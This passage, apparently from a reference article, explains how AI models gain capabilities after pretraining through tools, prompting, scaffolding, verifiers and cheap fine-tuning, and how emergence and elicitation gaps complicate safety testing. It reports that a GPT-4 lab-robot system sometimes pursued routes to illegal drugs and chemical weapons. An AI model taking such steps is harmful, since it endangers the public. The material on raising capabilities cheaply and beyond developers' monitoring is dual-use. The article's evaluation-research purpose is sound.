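# How AI models gain capabilities after release without new pretraining, and whether the gains can be foreseen

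## What a released AI model is, and what can still change

AI models often gain abilities after their developers have finished the most expensive stage of building them. A model may succeed at tasks it previously failed when someone finds a better way to word a request, a company connects it to a search engine, or a research group trains it on a few thousand more examples. Davidson, Denain and colleagues named these techniques post-training enhancements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They matter for safety because developers test a model for dangerous abilities around the time of its release, and those tests cover only the abilities people know how to draw out at that time.

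### How a model gets its weights

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it. Each is built around a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a model has anywhere from millions to over a trillion weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, and anyone who has the file containing them and enough computers can run it.

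Nobody types the weights in. They come out of pretraining, the first and usually most expensive training run. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and has the model guess each token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses the training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the correct tokens become more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that training maximises as

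Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for all the weights. Nothing in that sum mentions arithmetic, chemistry or French. Models pick these up because they help in guessing the next token, and a developer who wants to know which abilities a finished model has must go and test for them.

The size of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Davidson and colleagues estimate this at about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 13 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of text needs roughly 8 × 10²² operations. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, they use a common estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost of about $50 million. Costs have risen since then, and few organisations can pay to develop a leading system from scratch. Bengio, Clare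 and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, with pretraining alone occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

### From base model to release

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions, so the developer trains it further in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Where a program can check the result, as with a maths answer or code that must run, the developer can reward correct answers directly, without human judges. All these methods change the weights, usually with far less data than pretraining used. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements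 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them.

The "post-training" in "post-training enhancement" means after pretraining, so the term includes fine-tuning that the developer does before release. Davidson and colleagues' survey lists InstructGPT, OpenAI's work training GPT-3 to follow instructions, as an example. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the narrower term "post-deployment enhancements" for changes made after release.

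Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through a chatbot or an interface that other companies' software calls (an API), or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A developer can restrict or withdraw access to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Weights can also spread without the developer deciding to publish them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

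People measure models before and after release with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Some coding benchmarks use pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts is correct. Training text now covers much of the internet and may include a benchmark's questions, so benchmark owners often keep a private set.

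### The model and the system around it

A benchmark score measures a system, which includes the model, the prompt, the tools, the program that runs the model and the computing time it gets. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

A model asked for 4,817 × 6,392 must, on its own, produce the answer token by token from what its weights encode about multiplication, and it may well get some digits wrong. A small program around the model can correct this without changing any weights. The program adds a note to the prompt explaining that any expression between two special marks will go to a calculator. When the model outputs the expression between the marks, the program pauses it, runs the calculation, inserts 30,790,264 into the text and lets the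 model continue. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has.

The program in this example is a simple scaffold, or harness. More elaborate ones build the prompts, run tool calls, store notes and run the model in a loop of acting and checking until a task is done. Their effect can be large even when they add no outside tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In mid-2026, its official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

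OpenAI sells the model and so had reason to look for a higher score, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later found a similar gap with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% under a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. At the "low" reasoning effort setting, the scores are 17.5% and 98.0%. The same weights therefore scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already used both of the settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so that model's lower score understated what OpenAI's customers were already using.

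### Five ways to get more from a finished model

Davidson and colleagues sort post-training enhancements into five types.

A released model can be given tools, such as a calculator, a search engine, a web browser or a database from which it retrieves relevant passages. A prompt can be enough to introduce a tool, as with the calculator above, and then the weights don't change. But developers often get more reliable tool use by fine-tuning the model on examples. Toolformer did this with a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools, so the versions with and without tools also have different weights.

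Prompting changes only the model's input. A user can put a few solved examples before the question, or ask the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). Step-by-step reasoning works partly because the model does more computation, since it may produce ten times as much text before answering.

Scaffolding can include programs that organise many calls to a model. One example, Language Agent Tree Search, treats a programming task as a tree of partial solutions. At each of up to eight levels, it prompts the model for five continuations and, in a separate call for each, a reflection on its progress. That makes up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls, where a plain prompt makes one.

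A model gives different answers on different tries, so a system can generate several and choose among them. The simplest method is a majority vote, which needs no training. A stronger method adds a verifier, a copy of the model that researchers have fine-tuned to grade answers. The system generates a hundred candidates and submits the one the verifier grades highest. Grading doesn't change the model that writes the answers, but the verifier adds new weights to the system.

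The last type is better data for fine-tuning, which always changes the weights. Researchers have cleaned scientific papers while preserving the mathematical notation, or trained a small model to imitate a larger model's detailed explanations. In one study, a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, and the researchers ran the solutions in a Python interpreter, discarded those that failed, and trained the model on the rest.

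The table gives one example of each type, with Davidson and colleagues' estimates of what it costs in computation.

| Type | Example | Do the weights change? | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Yes | about 0.1% | same as before |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | No | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | No | none | about 80 times |
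| Choosing among solutions | Verifier with 100 candidates | Only in the copy that grades | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| Fine-tuning data | Self-written coding puzzles | Yes | about 0.04% | same as before |

The types overlap in practice. An agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, usually combines a scaffold, tools and careful prompts, and may run on a model fine-tuned for the purpose.

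Developers also keep changing their own models after release. Bengio and colleagues describe how they routinely collect feedback, fine-tune again and connect models to sources of recent facts, all without a new pretraining run. This makes it hard for regulators to define "the model". Under the European Commission's guidelines to the EU's AI Act, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, anything the original provider does after the large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Every example in the table falls far below that threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes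 that few current modifications should reach it. The blog's lawyers also say they have seen fine-tuning with much less compute change a model's capabilities materially.

### Who can make the changes, and what they cost

The developer can make every change on the list. An ordinary chatbot user can mostly change only the prompt, though users have found many gains that way. A company that reaches the model through an API can also add tools, build scaffolds and pay for many attempts at each question, and AI companies often let such customers fine-tune a model on their own data without giving them the weights. The developer still sees the traffic and can cut a customer off. Someone who has downloaded open weights can make all five types of change, and no one can monitor what they do.

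These changes are cheap enough that they aren't limited to a few large firms. In the 2023 survey, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Applied to the $50 million estimate for GPT-4, those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent under $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Some fine-tuning takes a larger share, such as the fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers, which took about 10% of pretraining compute. The estimates also leave out human labour. One verifier in the survey took little compute to train but needed 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps, which at five seconds each is more than a thousand hours of work.

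The 1% figure is also from 2023. Bengio and colleagues now call post-training "moderately compute-intensive", and the leading developers probably spend a larger share on it than the survey suggests. The figure is still a fair guide to what an outsider needs to add one narrow skill. The computation per answer is a smaller obstacle than the table suggests. A company serving millions of users will hesitate to pay two hundred times as much for each reply, but someone who wants a single dangerous result has to pay only once.

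In an early example from 2023, Boiko and colleagues linked several instances of GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a laboratory robot that handles liquids. When told to synthesise ibuprofen, the system looked up the chemistry, planned a procedure and wrote code for the robot. Anderljung and colleagues report that it would in some cases also pursue viable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. They take this as a sign that AI is beginning to be able to help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. They separately argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after deployment. They attribute this partly to emergence, the appearance in larger models of abilities that smaller ones lack, and partly to what people do with a model after its release. The two explanations call for different tests and rules, so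 when a deployed model turns out to have an unexpected dangerous capability, it matters whether that capability came from the scale of the training run or from later work on the model.

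## Two kinds of surprise: larger models and better use of the same model

Physicists and biologists used the word "emergence" long before language models existed, for cases where adding more of the same thing changes how the whole behaves. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) narrowed the term to abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper argues that nobody could therefore have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of test score against training compute, the score for an emergent ability stays at the level of random guessing up to some threshold, then climbs well above that level.

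The pattern stood out because other effects of scale are regular. A model's loss, the error in its guesses about the next token, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, and researchers have followed that curve across more than seven orders of magnitude. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls it paradoxical that a developer can forecast a model's loss before training it but not which tasks the model will be able to do.

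### Abilities that appear with scale

The arithmetic curve comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. The task is three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, and the prompt includes two solved examples. GPT-3 models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then the score jumps at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion weights. The ability to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers appears only in the largest version, which has 175 billion weights and took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Google's LaMDA models show the same pattern on the BIG-Bench task, but their score rises above zero only at about 10²³ operations, roughly five times GPT-3's threshold.

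Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations do no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ do much better. On another benchmark, Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt contained a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM without any such redesign, and the score rose well above chance between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, so GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from its flat curve.

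Each point on these curves requires a separate, expensive training run. The curves therefore have few points, and a steep but continuous climb between two neighbouring sizes looks the same as a sudden jump. The size at which an ability appears also depends on how a developer trains the model, and better training can lower it. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion weights and GPT-3 with 175 billion score near chance, while PaLM beats chance with 62 billion. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest this is because PaLM had better training data, including more code and more languages, and a more suitable design.

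### Untapped ability in models already in use

A year earlier, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had described two different surprises in one paragraph. One was that GPT-3 models learned arithmetic as they grew, although nobody had trained them on it specifically. The other was that people sometimes discover a capability only after release. Users of a model that links images and text found that its pictures improved markedly, with no increase in the model's size, when they added "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video-game engine) to the request.

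An elicitation overhang is the untapped capability of models already in use that later techniques could bring out. (Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the best performance it can reach on a task.) The older and more common phrase is "capabilities overhang". Anderljung and colleagues apply it to the way users keep discovering prompts that raise a model's performance, and they credit a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. But Clark (2022), in *Import AI 310*, was discussing scale. He was writing about a list of 137 emergent abilities compiled by Jason Wei, the emergence paper's lead author, and inferred from it that "today's models are far more capable than we think". He reasoned that people knew about those abilities only because someone had built tests for them, and nobody had built tests for everything else.

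The inference conflates things that call for different remedies. Wei's list documents what changes when models grow, while Clark's conclusion is about what existing models can do that nobody has checked. An ordinary question could reveal an ability of that kind, without any new technique. A longer list of tests would therefore help find such abilities, but not those that appear only under a technique nobody has invented. By March 2023 Clark had moved closer to the idea of abilities that depend on future techniques. Willison (2023) quoted him as writing that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, that nobody at OpenAI or its partners knew its true extent at release, and that everyone would discover it together over the coming years.

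OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) has since used the phrase in yet another sense, for the gap between what the tools make possible and what an ordinary user does with them. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, someone at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. The average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as much. This gap closes when people adopt methods that others already know. A safety tester who keeps up with current practice can use those methods too, so the gap need not keep her from finding what a model can do.

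People disagree about how large the elicitation overhang is and whether it is growing. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies rush to the next model before anyone understands the current one, and that safety rules tied to measured capabilities therefore trigger too late. One commenter's best guess was that the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out the easily reached abilities. Another asked for an example of something useful that current models fail at and better elicitation would fix. The poster replied that three years from now people will know much more about how to use today's models, just as they now know much more than they did three years ago. That disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can demonstrate an undiscovered technique. A third commenter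 suggested testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with every technique now available.

### A notation for the difference

In this reference's own notation, S(w, e) is the average score on one fixed test of a model used with technique e, where w is the model's weights as the developer released them. The technique can be any of the five types of post-training enhancement. These include further fine-tuning of w, so a fine-tuned copy counts as the original model plus a technique.

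Suppose an older model w₀ with an older technique e₀ gives way to a newer model w₁ with a newer technique e₁. The whole change in score, S(w₁, e₁) − S(w₀, e₀), is the sum of three terms:

scale term: S(w₁, e₀) − S(w₀, e₀)

technique term: S(w₀, e₁) − S(w₀, e₀)

interaction: [S(w₁, e₁) − S(w₁, e₀)] − [S(w₀, e₁) − S(w₀, e₀)]

A scale surprise is a jump in the scale term that we had no reason to expect from smaller models. An elicitation surprise is a jump that comes from changing e while w stays the same. The interaction measures how much more the new technique improves the new model than it improved the old one.

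For a model whose weights are already out in the world, only e can change, and this has a simple consequence. Write E(t) for the set of techniques that people know at date t, and b for a fixed budget per task. The best known score is then

B(w, t) = the largest S(w, e) among all e in E(t) that cost no more than b.

When someone discovers a technique, E(t) grows, and it never shrinks because everyone can still use the old methods. The maximum at a later date is therefore taken over all the earlier techniques and any new ones, so B(w, t) can rise or stay the same but cannot fall. If b is a sum of money and computing gets cheaper, more techniques become affordable, which can also raise B(w, t).

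The result holds only if the test, the budget and the weights stay fixed and S is a true average. A tester who tries fifty prompts on a small test and reports the best score will see a rise from luck alone. The result also doesn't cover products, because a company can change the model behind its chatbot or block a kind of request. Users then get less than before, although anyone with a copy of the old weights loses nothing. There is no similar guarantee for larger models. Anderljung and colleagues cite tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled further.

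The inequality doesn't show how much B(w, t) will rise, or whether it will rise at all. Let B*(w) be the best score that any technique within the budget would ever reach, including techniques nobody has thought of. The elicitation overhang at date t is B*(w) − B(w, t). The elicitation gap of a particular test is B*(w) − S(w, e), where e is the technique the tester used, so it is at least as large as the overhang. OpenAI's two changed settings on ARC-AGI-3 closed part of the benchmark's elicitation gap, but OpenAI's products already used those settings, so the higher score is no evidence that anyone had discovered anything new about the model.

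Nobody can observe B*(w). Each discovery gives a lower bound on the overhang that existed just before it. If a search finds nothing, that is some reason to think little is left, but it doesn't set an upper bound. Most of the direct evidence about the overhang therefore comes from the record of past discoveries.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

The discovery Anderljung and colleagues had in mind is chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved examples before each question. Examples in an ordinary prompt of this kind contain only a question and its answer, but theirs also included the steps in between. If a cook has six rows of four eggs and breaks five, the ordinary example gives only the answer, 19, while the chain-of-thought example says that six rows of four make 24 eggs and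 that 24 minus 5 is 19. A model that continues the pattern of its prompt then writes out steps for the new question too.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested the method on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, PaLM with 540 billion weights got 17.9% right with ordinary examples in the prompt and 56.9% with eight chain-of-thought examples. The previous best result, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model that researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of such problems and paired with a verifier.

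Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then removed the examples. For every kind of task, they added the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", before the model's answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. They read the result as a hint of "untapped and understudied" abilities in large models, a description that closely matches the idea of an elicitation overhang.

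OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The paper on worked examples first appeared twenty months later, in January 2022, and the one on the single sentence appeared in May 2022, two years after the announcement. These delays need two qualifications. Text-davinci-002 was a later descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, so its weights had changed since 2020. Wei, Tay and colleagues also credit two works from 2021 with putting intermediate steps into prompts or training examples, which shortens the delay for the general idea. The comparison within each experiment avoids these problems because the researchers ran the same weights on the same questions and changed only the prompt. The 61-point rise on MultiArith is therefore purely a change in e, and anyone with access to the model could have used the sentence that produced it.

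### Why the technique also counts as emergent

By this account, chain-of-thought prompting is a clear example of an elicitation surprise. Yet the emergence paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues lists it as an emergent ability, because they also count a technique as emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until it is used on a large enough model. On maths word problems with LaMDA, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more.

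PaLM's scores on GSM8K show how strongly the effect depends on size. Wei, Wang and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| PaLM version | Ordinary examples | Chain-of-thought examples | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| 62 billion weights | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| 540 billion weights | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The score rises by 52.0 points from the smallest model with ordinary examples to the largest model with chain-of-thought examples. Increasing scale alone adds 13.0 points, and switching to chain-of-thought examples alone subtracts 0.8. The remaining 39.8 points, more than three quarters of the improvement, come from the interaction between the two changes.

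Whether scale or prompting produced the ability therefore depends on the starting point. Someone who already has the 540-billion-weight model and learns about the prompt sees a gain of 39.0 points from elicitation. Someone already using the prompt on the 8-billion-weight model who then gets the larger one sees a gain of 52.8 points from scale. Both measurements are correct. The question has a definite answer only for a particular model on a particular date, and for a model that is already deployed the answer is always elicitation, because its size is fixed.

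Other techniques have thresholds too, and they are spread over a very wide range. These come from the emergence paper's own list:

| Technique | Smallest training run at which it helped (operations) | Weights | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to write out steps in eight-digit addition | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million | LaMDA |
| Using supplied text to check facts | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion | Gopher |
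| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion | FLAN |
| Chain-of-thought examples on maths problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion | LaMDA |
| "Let's think step by step" | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | GPT-3 |

The largest threshold is more than three thousand times the smallest, so not all of these techniques need a big model. Some also turned out to work on smaller models than first reported. Fine-tuning on instructions harmed models with 8 billion weights or fewer and helped at 68 billion, with no sizes tested in between. Soon afterwards another group, Sanh and colleagues, got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-weight model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights, which people rated above much larger models.

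This interaction makes it harder to test techniques cheaply. Researchers like to try ideas on small models because they cost little to run and many have public weights. A researcher who tried chain-of-thought prompting on the 8-billion-weight PaLM would have correctly concluded that it slightly harmed that model's performance. If many techniques follow this pattern, small-model experiments will tend to understate what the same techniques do for the largest models, which raise the most concern.

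The two kinds of surprise are also more closely linked than their definitions suggest. PaLM with 62 billion weights scored 29.9% with the better prompt, beating PaLM with 540 billion weights and the ordinary prompt, which scored 17.9%. The smaller model was already big enough for the task and needed a better prompt, but someone who had seen small models fail with ordinary prompts might have concluded that the task needed a much larger model. Whenever a new technique lowers the size at which an ability appears, every existing model between the new threshold and the old one already had that ability untapped.

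Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning without any such prompt. This moves the technique from e into w for later models, but the effect of the next unknown technique on those models is still uncertain.

### The mirage critique

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the strongest case against emergence. It argues that the jumps come mostly from the choice of metric. Exact match, the usual metric for arithmetic, gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with independent probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the exact-match score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The underlying skill improves in equal steps, but on a graph of exact-match scores the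 model seems to gain the ability suddenly.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a similar effect. If a model gives the right option a probability of 29% and a wrong one 31%, it scores nothing on the question. If a slightly larger model reverses the two figures, it scores a full point. Van Duijn and colleagues describe loss and token-level probability as changing smoothly and predictably where accuracy and exact match jump. When the critics scored arithmetic by closeness to the right answer, the curves became much less abrupt.

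Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They checked the loss on six of their emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose test scores were flat. But they thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation. They argued that a lack of partial credit does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly above chance, or why jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model picks one answer and has no long string of tokens to get right. The critics attribute the classification jumps to the flipping of close probabilities described above, which is reasonable but does not explain why the flips should cluster at one model size.

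Anderljung and colleagues object on practical grounds. People care how often a self-driving car crashes and whether a maths answer is right. A smooth substitute would still be useful if it predicted the measure that jumps, but nobody knows beforehand which substitute to choose, and different choices give different forecasts. For example, they ask whether a wrong answer to a maths question is "less wrong" when the number is close to the correct one, or when the model made only a single mistaken operation.

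*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that smooth metrics flatten some jumps in performance but that discontinuities persist in other forms. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two separate groups, with some runs learning the task and others not. Another discontinuity is a reorganisation of the network's internal workings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses a different standard, taken from the study of complex systems, in which a system has an emergent property when a description with a few high-level variables can replace a description of all its parts, as temperature can stand in for the motion of countless molecules. The shape of a benchmark curve, whether steep or smooth, doesn't settle whether a property is emergent in this sense.

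The two camps agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Both accept that loss improves smoothly, that many test scores jump, and that some of the jumps depend on how the test is scored. They disagree about how much the loss helps a forecaster. Wei, Tay and colleagues found that they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the jump would come.

Neither answer would help much in predicting how a deployed model will improve, because the whole argument concerns how S(w, e) changes as models get larger while the technique stays fixed. If the critics are completely right, a developer with the right metric can forecast how the next model will do with today's prompts, but not with prompts that people invent after release. If the jumps are real, any jump has already happened by the time the model is trained, and a tester can find it by running the test. PaLM's score rose from 17.9%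 to 56.9% with the same weights and the same metric, so the choice of metric can't have created the difference.

The critique does affect how to interpret the size of an elicitation gain. In the five-token example, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 takes the score from 17% to 59%, close to PaLM's gain from the better prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting may have made each reasoning step moderately more reliable, and all-or-nothing scoring may have turned that into a tripling of the score. The gain would then be less mysterious, but just as large for anyone who needs correct answers.

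### Is it all in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, argue that it accounts for most of what others call emergence. They thought earlier tests had failed to separate what a model can do from the help it gets from the prompt. So they tested 18 models, with between 60 million and 175 billion weights, without instruction training or examples in the prompt. In more than a thousand experiments on 22 tasks, they found no good evidence of abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably. They conclude that the supposed emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with the model's memory and its knowledge of language.

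Lu and colleagues' account can accommodate the success of "Let's think step by step", even though the prompt contains no examples to learn from. Kojima and colleagues presented that success as a correction to the view that large models succeed mainly by learning from a few examples. But their best-known scores come from a model with instruction training, and Lu and colleagues hold that such training lets a model connect an instruction to examples it has already seen. They treat this as an implicit form of in-context learning, a definition broad enough to cover nearly anything a prompt can do.

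The claim does not rule out untapped capability, because it does not imply that B*(w) equals what testers have already measured and that no new technique can raise a given model's score. A prompt is a technique, and in-context learning is the process by which prompts have their effect. If a model fails a task without examples and succeeds with good ones, S(w, e) has changed because e changed. An evaluator who tried only the bare question would have underestimated the model, whatever researchers call the process. The claim also concerns only prompts, while fine-tuning, calculators, search engines and verifiers raise scores in other ways.

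Lu and colleagues do weaken a different worry, that a model might have skills it will use unasked. If its abilities depend on instructions and examples, somebody has to supply those instructions and examples and know roughly what to ask for. That reduces the danger from a model acting on its own initiative, but it does much less about a person with a harmful purpose, who will supply the instructions willingly. Boiko and colleagues' GPT-4 system wrote code for a laboratory robot using manuals that its scaffold gave it. This may well have been in-context learning, but the system was still able to run the robot.

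## How a gain in capability is measured

A model's test score reflects both the model and how it was used, including settings smaller than the prompt, the tools and the scaffold. NAAIMES is an international network whose ten members include the UK and the US. Its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells them to record how much reasoning effort they allowed, whether the developer's safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran the model. The same model's abilities can differ between companies because they may set different limits on how much text it takes in, or round its weights to fewer digits to save memory.

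The rule for counting successes can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each question on each try, and its tries are independent. A tester who allows one try will report about 40%. A tester who allows three tries and counts a question as solved if any of them works will report 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A tester who requires at least two successes out of three will report 35%.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, writes that a single number is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that the metric has to account for spending when scores keep rising with it. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that standard tests cap how much computing an agent may use and that raising the cap changes the measured capability.

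### The elicitation gap and its budget

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the best score it could reach within a stated budget of money, labour and computing time. Without a budget, the gap has no definite size, because fine-tuning is allowed and a team with unlimited money could keep fine-tuning until it had in effect trained a new model.

The right budget depends on which users the tester is worried about. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. One person with a free weekend and $100 will get less out of a model than ten engineers with six months and $1 million. The same test result can therefore be close to what the individual could get from the model but far below what the engineers could.

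The gap runs from the measured score S(w, e) up to B*(w), and B(w, t), the best score that techniques known at date t would reach within the budget, divides it into two parts:

B*(w) − S(w, e) = [B(w, t) − S(w, e)] + [B*(w) − B(w, t)]

The part B(w, t) − S(w, e) is a testing shortfall. It arises when the tester misses something that other people already know how to do. The rest is the elicitation overhang. OpenAI reduced a testing shortfall on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the settings, while the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting brought out some of the overhang.

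Nobody can observe B*(w), and even B(w, t) is impractical to measure, because a tester would have to try every known technique in every combination. Ten prompts, five sets of tools, four scaffolds and three levels of reasoning effort make 600 combinations, even without fine-tuning. AISI points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. A team can plot its score against hours spent and see whether the curve flattens, but a flat curve may only mean that the team has run out of ideas.

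### The compute-equivalent gain

What researchers can measure is the gain from a particular enhancement. Comparing such gains is awkward, because ten more points on a maths test and ten more points on a knowledge test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a common unit, the amount of extra pretraining that would have produced the same improvement. They call it the compute-equivalent gain, and the calculation has four steps:

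1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have. The models compared should be the best achievable with their training compute, since otherwise the comparison underestimates the effect of scaling.

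Step 3 is the hardest because it usually requires a training run that nobody has done. Davidson and colleagues used only other people's published results, looking for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement outperformed a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

Toolformer, one of these cases, is GPT-J fine-tuned to use five tools. GPT-J has 6.7 billion weights, and its pretraining used about 1.5 × 10²² operations. The fine-tuning covered 2,000 batches of 128 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 262 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to roughly 10¹⁹ operations, which Davidson and colleagues round to 0.1% of the pretraining compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about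 dates. Dividing GPT-3's training compute by GPT-J's gives a gain of more than 20.

On a set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat OPT, a model trained with about seven times as much compute, so the gain there is more than a factor of 7. On translation it showed no significant improvement, although one of its tools was a translator. The factor of 20 may not be due entirely to tools. GPT-J and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so some of Toolformer's lead over GPT-3 may come from differences in design or training data.

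When the published results contain no suitable pair, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimate the gain from how quickly scores rise with compute. In one study, a verifier trained on human judgements of each reasoning step beat one trained only on final answers by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one using final answers alone. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain corresponds to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

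The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates for eight enhancements, with the task on which each did best and the results on other tasks.

| Enhancement | Largest compute-equivalent gain | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | more than 20 (facts, maths, dates) | more than 7 on question answering, none on translation |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | more than 43 (one next-word test) | almost none on two others |
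| Solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 (a set of language tasks) | about 2 on two question sets |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 67 (joining letters from words) | about 9 on two maths sets, less on others |
| Verifier grading 100 candidates | more than 26 (maths word problems) | no other test |
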